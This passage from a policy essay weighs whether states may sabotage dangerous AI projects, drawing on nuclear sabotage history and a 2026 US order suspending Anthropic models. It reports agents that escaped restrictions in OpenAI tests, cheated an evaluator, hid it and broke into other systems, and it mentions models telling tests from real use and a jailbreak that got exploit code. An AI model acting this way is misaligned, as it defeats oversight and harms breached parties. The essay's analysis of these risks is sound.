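The strongest evidence comes from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, on cybersecurity exercises. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up, reports that they got round these restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human directed the individual steps.

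The conditions were unusual. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models were running with reduced safeguards. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that some tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended. The agents therefore looked for other ways to satisfy the evaluation.

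Whether OpenAI lost control depends on the definition. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks it did, because the agents took over a large part of the company's computing infrastructure. On the UN panel's definition, people have lost control of a system once they have no dependable way to steer it, limit it or shut it down, which might cover those days in July. But the International AI Safety Report's stricter definition requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, and OpenAI did regain it.

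Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN panel, says in its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control of AI: a goal that conflicts with what people intended, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. All three came together at OpenAI. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

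Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) reject the panel's emphasis in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the system did what OpenAI had built it to do, since the company gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and barely enforced the rules. This reading weakens the fifth premise, because governments have ordinary ways of dealing with corporate negligence. It doesn't refute the first, because a careless company can still be dangerous.

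Among broader reviews, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) judges that AI systems are not yet capable enough to cause a loss of control, although evidence of the abilities they would need is growing. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds such scenarios only weakly plausible, but attributes this result to immature testing methods and warns against concluding that the risk is low.

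Forecasts of the overall risk vary widely. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimate was a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median for superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, was 0.38 per cent. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) cites a 50 per cent estimate of existential catastrophe from Paul Christiano, then head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute.

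The questions differ, so these numbers aren't strictly comparable. None of them is about a single company over the next eight weeks.

### Whether it is close

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the most detailed arguments that the danger may be near. Its co-authors include Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. An intelligence explosion, which is much like the intelligence recursion that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, would compress years of AI progress into months or less.

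Better AI supplies more research labour, but discoveries also become harder to make. The paper describes the balance between these effects with a number, *r*. If *r* is above 1, the extra labour outweighs the added difficulty and progress accelerates. If it is below 1, progress slows. Central estimates of *r* for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. Averages from these areas imply that each doubling of software quality would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months, and progress would then be more than ten times as fast as it is today.

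For two of the three areas, the range of uncertainty includes values below 1, at which there would be no explosion. The calculation also leaves out possible shortages of computing power and data, and it starts from the point when AI does all the research, which hasn't happened yet. Chan and colleagues think the gains from automation are probably approaching the level needed for an explosion but have not reached it. Some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI will be able to complete months-long research projects by mid-2028, but none of this evidence establishes an eight-week deadline.

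A government would also struggle to check such a deadline. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that there is no agreed measure of how far AI has automated AI research. Chan and colleagues note that much of the relevant data exists only inside the companies. This supports MIRI's doubts about what a foreign intelligence service could predict.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) take some comfort from the Hugging Face attack because the agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. If dangerous abilities always develop gradually and visibly, a government has time to wait for more evidence.

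But future systems may be better at hiding dangerous abilities. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Developers could therefore release a model without noticing that it has a dangerous ability. They also consider it plausible that AI progress will plateau by 2030, and plausible that it will accelerate dramatically. This range is too wide to be of much help to a government that must decide this month.

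### Whether the state has the right target

Even a good intelligence service could be wrong more often than right. Suppose that 5 per cent of the AI projects it investigates are truly catastrophic. It issues a warning about 90 per cent of those, but also about 10 per cent of the harmless ones. If it investigates 1,000 projects, 50 are catastrophic and it flags 45 of them. The other 950 are harmless, but it flags 95 of those too. The chance that a given warning is right is therefore:

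0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045 (correct warnings)

0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 (false alarms)

0.045 ÷ (0.045 + 0.095) = 0.045 ÷ 0.14 ≈ 32 per cent

A minister who hears that the service catches 90 per cent of dangerous projects may not realise that about two in three of its warnings are false. The main reason is that harmless projects are so much more common than catastrophic ones. The result changes a great deal with the base rate, the share of investigated projects that are catastrophic:

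| Base rate | Correct warnings per 1,000 projects | False alarms per 1,000 projects | Chance that a warning is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 9 | 99 | 8 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 45 | 95 | 32 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 180 | 80 | 69 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 450 | 50 | 90 per cent |

Catching more of the dangerous projects would barely make a service's warnings more reliable. At the 5 per cent base rate, even if the service missed none of them, only 34 per cent of the projects it flagged would be dangerous. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent instead would raise that share to 83 per cent.

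Nobody knows the base rate, because no AI project has yet caused a catastrophe of this kind. The survey figure of 5 per cent is no substitute, since it describes the risk from AI as a whole. Nor can anyone measure the service's false-alarm rate, because a project that has not yet caused a disaster may still cause one.

Stolen test results might not show how dangerous a project is either. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) quotes the International AI Safety Report's warning that benchmark results alone "cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk". OpenAI had full access to its own systems but did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July, six days after the break-in at Hugging Face ended.

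The intelligence on Iraq before the 2003 war shows that a false alarm can survive scrutiny. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded the following March. Their search team found no stockpiles, only some old and degraded munitions. In 2005 a presidential commission concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about these weapons.

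Much of the case that Iraq had a biological weapons programme came from an Iraqi engineer in Germany, codenamed Curveball, who described mobile weapons laboratories. American analysts relied on German reports of his account. In 2011 he admitted that he had made the story up. A second source had seemed to support him, but American military intelligence had labelled that source a fabricator in May 2002.

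The agencies had some reason to be suspicious. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors had found a nuclear programme far more advanced than the agencies had believed, and Iraq had repeatedly deceived the inspectors since. But this history made the analysts too ready to treat a lack of evidence as a sign of concealment. In the eight-week case, an intelligence service could easily take the host government's denial as a sign of concealment too. The company might also mislead the service by exaggerating what its systems can do in order to impress investors.

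A mistaken raid on an AI company would normally do much less harm than the Iraq war, which led to the deaths of well over 100,000 civilians. But leaders could also be less careful about the evidence because a mistake would do less harm.

### Whether the act will avert the danger, and whether only the act will

Once the police find the bomb, they can disarm it and the danger is over. Disabling an AI facility ends the danger only if the danger is confined to that building. The company may keep copies of the system elsewhere, and a competitor may be only a few months behind.

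The timing is also difficult. If the saboteurs act too early, the company can rebuild before the dangerous stage, but if they wait too long, the system may already be running on other machines. Chan and colleagues describe the possibility of escaped systems forming persistent networks outside their operators' infrastructure. Destroying the original facility would not stop such a network. The attack could also increase the danger if the company cut its safety tests to make up for lost time.

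The fifth premise is weakest when the company is merely careless. Kapoor and Narayanan think known methods of controlling AI agents would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, though they don't expect those methods to be enough for more capable agents. A government that knows what the company is doing wrong could tell it how to fix the problem and offer to send engineers. Tucker and colleagues would rely on corporate liability. Liability gives a company a good reason to be careful, but it is unlikely to produce a judgment within eight weeks and requires courts in the host state that are willing to act.

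In Iraq, UN inspections were already under way as an alternative to invasion. The inspectors had returned in November 2002, and the approaching invasion forced them to leave in March 2003 before they had finished. They had found no stockpiles, and the chief nuclear inspector had told the Security Council that there was no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The inspectors were producing better information than the defectors had.

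Doubts about several premises compound quickly. If a government is 70 per cent sure of the first of five premises, and 70 per cent sure of each later one assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all five are true is only about 17 per cent.

### When a small chance seems enough

Seventeen per cent may still seem like enough. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, even a one in a million reduction in its probability would save 8,000 lives on average, far more than the forty people at the facility. Some philosophers also count the people who would never be born. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point could be worth more than saving 100 million lives.

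People accept this kind of reasoning in ordinary life. Few people would board a plane with a 1 per cent chance of crashing, and engineers design nuclear reactors to withstand accidents that will probably never happen. The same reasoning is a reply to the false-alarm calculation, since a warning with a 32 per cent chance of being right is still alarming if it concerns the end of humanity. A government can apologise and pay compensation for a mistaken raid, but after extinction nobody would be left to correct the mistake of not acting.

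Bengio and colleagues call a less extreme version of the problem an "evidence dilemma". Evidence about AI risks emerges more slowly than AI improves, so a government that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. But they warn that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work.

The expected-value argument permits far too much, as Luban argued about torture. If a one in a million chance justifies a raid that might kill forty people, it would also justify bombing a university that might train the next generation of engineers. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Dick Cheney, the American vice-president, took a similar approach after September 11, arguing that if there was a 1 per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain. The weakness of the evidence about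 Iraq would hardly have mattered under that standard.

An intelligence service could compensate for weak evidence that an AI project is dangerous by describing a larger disaster. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. You don't believe him, but he can always promise a reward large enough to outweigh your doubts.

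Small chances also count against the raid. Suppose it reduces the risk of extinction by one in a million but has a one in 10,000 chance of starting a nuclear war that kills a billion people. On average, the raid would save 8,000 lives and kill 100,000 people. The host government could in turn count a tiny chance that the company's AI system will prevent a pandemic that would wipe out humanity. Each side could reach almost any answer by choosing which remote possibilities to include.

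One way to limit the argument is to set a minimum probability and ignore anything below it. The eighteenth-century French naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, which was roughly a healthy 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, a risk such men don't normally worry about. Any exact figure is somewhat arbitrary, like the thresholds in threshold deontology. A company could also stay below the minimum by dividing up its risks. If each of 100 experiments had a one in 20,000 chance of causing a disaster, each would fall below Buffon's figure, but the combined risk would be about one in 200, so the minimum would have to apply to the whole project.

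A minimum this low would not rule out the raid in the eight-week case, because a 32 per cent chance is far above it. A government could set a much higher minimum for killing people or attacking another state, such as requiring that the danger be more likely than not. One warning from the service would not meet that standard at a 5 per cent base rate, but the rule would also forbid acting on a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe. Supporters of the raid would find that absurd, and I think many other people would too if the operation risked only an empty building.

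A better limit is to require independent evidence. Suppose a second service, with the same accuracy and its own sources, investigates the company and also issues a warning. The chance that the danger is real rises from 32 per cent to 81 per cent. If the second service has only read the first one's file, the chance stays at 32 per cent. Officials can easily mistake a repeated claim for independent confirmation, as the Iraq case shows.

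An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, proposes a similar rule for American governors who want to use emergency powers over AI. It argues that a company's internal warning should not be enough on its own, and suggests requiring findings from a technical body independent of the company. In the eight-week case, the host government would probably not let such a body in, but a panel of outside engineers could still examine the service's evidence in secret. The panel would not provide a second source of evidence, but it might find that the service's conclusions were guesses.

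### Emergencies that a state could have prevented

The eight weeks begin when the warning arrives, but the state may have known about the general danger for years. In *Taking control*, originally written for the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, Miotti (2025) argues that governments can't wait until the risks are imminent, because the technology advances too quickly. He proposes an international system to detect dangerous projects, raise the alarm and shut them down, with regular drills to see how long a shutdown takes. Companies would have to show that their most powerful systems were safe before building them, so a government would no longer need to prove them dangerous.

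Wasil and colleagues recommended more modest steps to the US government in 2024. Inspectors would work inside AI companies, as they do at nuclear plants, and employees could call a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency. In their scenario, worried employees have nobody to contact and don't know whether anyone will take them seriously. The government would also agree with other countries on red lines and ways to warn each other quickly. Two years later, Chan and colleagues were still calling for better reporting from the companies and for emergency plans.

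These measures would remove much of the uncertainty that makes the eight-week case resemble an emergency. Inspectors could check the forecast, and an agreed procedure could stop the machines without a raid. A state that had time to create such arrangements but didn't cannot honestly claim that it never had a lawful alternative. Article 25's condition that a state must not have contributed to the situation is based on a similar idea.

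No state can send inspectors to another country without that country's consent. If the acting state spent years offering inspections and joint controls and the host refused them, the acting state has not caused its own emergency. Its case would be much weaker if it had refused to let anyone inspect its own laboratories. It could also have taken some precautions alone, such as protecting hospitals and power stations from an escaped AI system.

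A negligent government may still face a real emergency. Its citizens did not choose to ignore the warnings, and it would be harsh to let them die because their leaders did. The Model Penal Code, which has influenced the criminal law of many US states, offers a possible compromise. A person who recklessly creates an emergency can still plead necessity to a crime that requires intent, but not to one that requires only recklessness. Under a rule like this, a head of government who had recklessly ignored years of warnings might be justified in ordering the sabotage and still be guilty of manslaughter if a guard died.

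A leader who had taken office only a month earlier would have a better defence to the criminal charge. The host state could still hold her country responsible for its earlier failure to prepare, because a change of government does not cancel a state's obligations.

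## Whether sabotage and strikes have stopped dangerous programmes

An emergency exception is little use if the act it permits doesn't work. No state has admitted sabotaging an AI project to prevent a catastrophe, so the best evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programmes. In 2011 the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* counted only three targeted attacks outside wider bombing campaigns: on a heavy-water plant in Norway during the Second World War, an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007.

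The Norwegian case began much like the plan in the eight-week case. In February 1943 commandos wrecked the equipment that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear research, and killed nobody. The plant was running again within months, and American bombers attacked it that November, killing about twenty Norwegian civilians.

### Osirak

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed a French-built reactor at Osirak, near Baghdad, before it began operating. The attack took less than two minutes. Israel lost nobody, but a French technician died at the site. Israel had already tried sabotage. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* reports that Israeli agents damaged the reactor cores at a factory in France in 1979, and that they may also have murdered three engineers who worked for the Iraqi programme.

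Reiter accepts that Saddam Hussein wanted a bomb, but thinks the reactor was a poor way to get one. A bomb needs at least 5 kg of plutonium, and the Iraqis expected the reactor to yield about 2 kg a year, so they would have needed at least two and a half years of undetected production. They would also have had to move radioactive fuel rods about 1,200 times with French technicians on site every day. France could also have cut off the fuel.

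After the raid on Osirak, Saddam released a leading physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention and told him to build a weapon in secret. The programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so inspectors could confirm that the reactor was in ruins while the weapons work went on elsewhere. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), which draws on new Iraqi sources, finds that the raid triggered a covert weapons programme where none had existed, but forced it to take a slower technical route. Ten years later Iraq was on the verge of being able to make a bomb.

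Defenders of the 1981 raid on Iraq's reactor reply that Iraq still had no bomb when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted its work. Jeremy Tamsett, whose defence of the raid Reiter considers the best argued, says that losing the reactor pushed Iraq into enriching uranium, which it never mastered. Amos Yadlin, one of the pilots in 1981, argues in INSS's *The Begin Doctrine* that the strikes on Iraq and Syria delayed both programmes far longer than engineers would have predicted. But he attributes much of the delay to later events that a government planning a raid can't count on, above all the 2003 invasion of Iraq and the Syrian civil war.

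Historians have good evidence that the Iraqi programme grew after the raid, but they are less sure how much of that growth the raid caused. Former Iraqi scientists disagree about how serious the weapons work was beforehand, and critics accuse one of the main witnesses of exaggerating his own role. Iraq was also at war with Iran, which gave Saddam another reason to want a bomb.

Twelve days after the raid, the UN Security Council condemned it by 15 votes to none, with the United States in favour. *Resolution 487 (1981)* described the attack as a serious threat to the whole system of nuclear inspections, said that Iraq was entitled to redress, and called on Israel to open its nuclear facilities to inspectors. Israel said nothing about the Syrian strike until 2018. Yadlin thinks this silence prevented a war, because it let Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, avoid responding to an attack that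 nobody had claimed.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Over six months from late 2009, Iran removed 900 to 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges, according to diplomats quoted by Warrick in *Iran Nuclear Facility Recovers From Cyberattack*. Its engineers quickly replaced them and kept production steady. The link between the removals and the worm is partly an inference. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) point out in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that centrifuges of this type often broke anyway, though not usually in such numbers.

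If a tenth of the machines had been enriching uranium and then stood idle for all six months, Iran's direct loss would have been 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 months of output, or about 18 days. American officials have claimed a delay of eighteen months to two years, according to *Stuxnet*, an article in *Inquiries Journal*. A figure that large would have to include indirect effects, such as slower expansion of the plant or engineers who no longer trusted their equipment. These effects may have been real, but outsiders can't measure them.

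In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), Barzashka calls the evidence that Stuxnet did damage "circumstantial and inconclusive" and suggests that the attack may have helped Iran by showing it where its security was weak. Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013) reports that intelligence agencies rejected her analysis and insisted that the worm had slowed production. Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium still grew from 839 kg in 2008 to 8,271 kg in 2013, according to the Cato Institute. The scholar Rebecca Slayton, in an exchange published by ISSF, estimates that the attackers spent hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran only tens of millions.

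The Stuxnet worm spread to tens of thousands of computers on three continents but did nothing to most of them, because it activated only when it found the specific equipment used at Natanz. It also gave other attackers a design to copy. David Albright, one of the analysts who studied the damage, doubted that such limited success was worth the likely retaliation. Many analysts saw the cyberattacks on US banks between 2011 and 2013 as a response to Stuxnet, and American prosecutors later charged seven Iranians over them.

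The best argument for the Stuxnet worm is that it allowed more time for diplomacy and gave Israel a reason to put off bombing. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran gave up about 98 per cent of its enriched uranium and accepted much closer inspection. Nobody can say how much the worm contributed to that. The agreement removed far more uranium than the worm had prevented Iran from making, but its main restraints began to collapse after the United States withdrew in 2018.

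### The killing of Iranian scientists

Between January 2010 and January 2012, assassins killed four Iranians whom press reports linked to the nuclear programme. Iran blamed Israel, which did not admit responsibility. The United States condemned the last of these killings and denied involvement in it. A fifth man, Fereydoon Abbasi, survived a bombing in November 2010, and a few months later Iran put him in charge of its atomic energy agency. In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western officials regarded as the former head of Iran's weapons work.

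Israel killed many more scientists, including Abbasi, during its open war with Iran in June 2025. Its ambassador to France, Joshua Zarka, told the Associated Press that at least 14 had been killed and that their loss would set the programme back by years.

There is no good public estimate of how long the killing of Iran's nuclear scientists delayed its programme. Killing a few experts can deprive a project of experience that nobody has written down, and can frighten students away from the field. But Iran was enriching far more uranium after the first killings than before them. After Fakhrizadeh's death, its parliament passed a law requiring higher enrichment and restricting inspections. In April 2021, days after sabotage cut the power at Natanz, Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. Iran had been breaching the 2015 agreement since 2019, so these attacks were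 not the only cause, but they gave Iranian hardliners a reason to go further.

Defenders of the killings say the scientists made themselves liable by helping to build a weapon. Steven David, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press that they were legitimate targets because they worked for a regime that called for Israel's elimination. This resembles McMahan's argument about the terrorist who created the threat. But the terrorist can end the danger by speaking, whereas a physicist who resigns leaves the programme running. The attackers must also be right about what each person does. Iranian officials denied that Darioush Rezaeinejad, an engineer shot in 2011, had any nuclear role, while foreign analysts linked him to research on detonators.

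In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer allows an army to attack weapons workers in the factory but not at home. By that standard most of the killings were wrong, since the assassins attacked people in their cars or homes, sometimes beside their families. A defender could reply that a scientist takes his knowledge home. But Walzer was writing about war, and Israel and Iran were not openly at war in 2010. If a government may kill people in peacetime because of what they know, it is hard to see why the permission would stop at weapons scientists.

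The argument from liability is much weaker for the engineers in the eight-week case, who don't intend to hurt anyone. Killing them could also make an accident more likely, because they may be the only people who understand how to control the system.

### Iran after the 2025 strikes

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The war lasted 12 days and killed around 30 people in Israel and, according to Iran's government, more than 1,000 in Iran. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli Strikes* concluded that the attacks had "effectively destroyed" Iran's enrichment programme, although some centrifuges and stocks of enriched uranium remained. President Donald Trump said the programme had been "obliterated". A leaked early assessment by American military intelligence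 estimated that the programme had been delayed by a few months, while the Pentagon later said the delay was closer to two years.

The strikes damaged the machines more than the uranium. Before the war Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. According to Newsmax's *IAEA Report* (2026), Western governments and the UN's nuclear inspectorate, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), believed in February 2026 that most of it was intact. Iran had stored much of its most enriched material in tunnels at Isfahan, which appear to have survived.

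The attacks also ended most inspections. Before June 2025, the IAEA had been inspecting Iranian facilities almost daily. Afterwards Iran suspended cooperation and barred inspectors from the bombed sites, and European governments reimposed UN sanctions in response, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025). Iran had declared a fourth enrichment plant on 12 June, and inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June, but the bombing started that day. CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 inspectors still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

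On 28 February 2026, eight months after the first strikes, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again. Trump said the purpose was to prevent Iran from building a nuclear weapon, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that the programme no longer existed. The attackers hit nuclear sites a second time, and the heaviest fighting ended in April. As of 13 November, the IAEA could not verify Iran's highly enriched uranium or another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Iran argued that it did not have to accept full monitoring while the United States was threatening to attack.

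Supporters of the strikes can fairly say that Iran has lost most of its known capacity to enrich uranium and has not tested a bomb, and the strikes probably did delay its programme. But the attacking governments now know much less about what remains, which gives them a reason to attack again. The Belfer Center brief warned in 2011 that a country at an early stage of nuclear research may give up after a strike, but one that has mastered the whole process can rebuild faster and has more reason to want a deterrent.

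### Covert regime change

A government that cannot destroy a programme for good may try to replace the leaders who want it. The political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke counted 64 covert US attempts to replace foreign governments between 1947 and 1989, and six open ones. Common Dreams' *The Third Door*, citing her book *Covert Regime Change*, reports that only 25 of the covert attempts brought an American-backed side to power. In a 2016 article for the *Washington Post*, O'Rourke gave 66 covert attempts and 26 successes. The success rate is about 39 per cent on either count.

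She also found that the targeted states were more likely to suffer civil war or mass killing in later years. Some were presumably unstable already, which may be why Washington thought it could topple their governments.

O'Rourke's figures cover attempts to change regimes, so they do not give the odds of disabling a laboratory. Changing a regime is often harder than delaying a programme. Saboteurs can stop a machine without affecting who governs the country, and a new government may keep its predecessor's programme. The figures are more useful as a warning about forecasts, since officials approved dozens of operations that failed even to install the people they wanted.

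### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

Iran has since shown that a state can put large computing sites out of action. On 1 March 2026, during its retaliation for the American and Israeli attack, its drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another damaged a third in Bahrain by landing nearby. Amazon expected a "prolonged" recovery because of the physical damage, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that Iran confirmed targeting Amazon's facilities, and that the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size.

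*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) describes how the strikes forced the sites offline and disrupted banking and payments. Customers also lost access to ride-hailing, food delivery and business software. According to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, the American military used Amazon's cloud to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but did not say whether the attacks had affected it. A month later, Iran reportedly hit Amazon's operations in Bahrain again.

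A data centre is a large building at a known address, and drones can put it out of service even if they don't destroy it. That makes the sabotage in the eight-week case look feasible. But there is no public evidence that the Gulf attacks delayed any AI project, and the known disruption mostly affected people using ordinary services. A government that attacked a shared data centre to stop one company's experiment could also cut off a hospital or a bank.

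### How AI differs from uranium enrichment

AI hardware is in some ways an easier target than Iran's centrifuges. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, usually in a few very large buildings. Delaney thinks these sites are currently fairly easy to sabotage or destroy, and that protecting them would take a lot of time and money. The chips are also hard to replace. Iran made its own centrifuges and replaced about a thousand of them despite sanctions, whereas most advanced AI chips come from one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan.

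However, the company could rent chips while it waited for new ones. If its progress depended only on computing power and it could rent half of what it had lost, a six-month shutdown would delay it by three months. After a first attack, it might also spread its training over several sites or move underground, much as Iraq dispersed and hid its nuclear work after Osirak.

The trained model is much harder to destroy. Its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, are a computer file that the company can copy and store in other countries. Iran could hide its uranium but not copy it. Early sabotage may interrupt training, but the company has probably saved its progress elsewhere. Once training is finished, destroying the building removes the machines that run the model but leaves all other copies intact. Rivals can also steal the weights. Delaney points out that a country able to do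 so might never fall far behind, and would then have less reason to attack.

Knowledge survives in both fields, but it probably spreads faster in AI, where researchers publish many of their methods and often change employers. A company that has trained a model once knows which expensive experiments it can skip the second time, and its competitors may know too.

Private ownership of AI projects makes the target harder to define. Saddam Hussein could decide the future of Iraq's nuclear programme, but no single government or company controls advanced AI. An attack on one firm's backups in a third country would also violate that country's sovereignty. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would have to deter companies as well as the states that host them.

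Private companies depend on suppliers, though, and suppliers can refuse to help them rebuild. France declined to replace the Osirak reactor, and Iraq never managed to build another. Chip makers and cloud providers could similarly turn a six-month delay into a much longer one by refusing to resupply a company. Before resorting to sabotage, a government with influence over these suppliers could also ask them to stop supplying the company.

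## Emergency orders against AI models in the United States

A government can stop an AI company on its own territory with an order. On 12 June 2026 the United States took two of the world's most powerful AI models out of use by sending a letter to their maker, Anthropic. The Straits Times' *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons* describes this as the first time a government had forced a company to withdraw a leading model. Officials claimed to be applying an export statute. The case is therefore a test of what a government does when it believes it faces an AI emergency and has no law written for one.

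### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, three days earlier. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to a small group of trusted partners, who used it to defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and almost any human expert.

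The US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as an order, effective immediately, to cut off access for every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off Fable 5 and a second model for everyone.

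The reported trigger was a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had used it to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code that exploited one of them. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, would not confirm this to a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks.

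On 26 June the government let a number of American organisations use Mythos again. Fable, the model with more safeguards, stayed offline until 1 July, the day after the department lifted the controls. S&P Global calls this a partial reversal, but *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) and Anthropic both say the department removed the controls completely. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often. It had also promised the government early access to its most advanced models, along with computing power for testing.

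Anthropic was already in a separate dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" in February. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the legal case for that label dubious and the case for the June order at least plausible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. His remark gives some reason to suspect that a grudge motivated the order, but he did not send the letter.

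### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence to export something, effective immediately. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department had often used such letters to keep chips and chip-making equipment from particular buyers in China, but had never used one to block every foreigner worldwide from accessing an AI model.

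Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, although its order covered people from every country. The department didn't explain what military-intelligence use it had in mind. It also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

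American law counts both sending technology abroad and releasing it to a foreigner inside the United States (a "deemed export") as exports. A model's weights fit this law well, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. But Fable's users send questions to a company's computers and get answers back, without ever receiving the weights.

The Harvard essay argues that answering a question does not release the technology behind the answer. The Commerce Department said in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology was not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations. The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can ask a model a vast number of questions and train its own model on the answers, as Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing. But engineers can also, with great effort, work out a program's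 source code from the finished program, and the regulations still don't treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

Rozenshtein also considers the theory that an answer could itself be controlled technology if it helped somebody build a cyberweapon. This would cover only some answers, so to justify cutting off every foreign user, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the dangerous answers.

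In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to the remote use of American technology. The vote suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover such use.

### The security case

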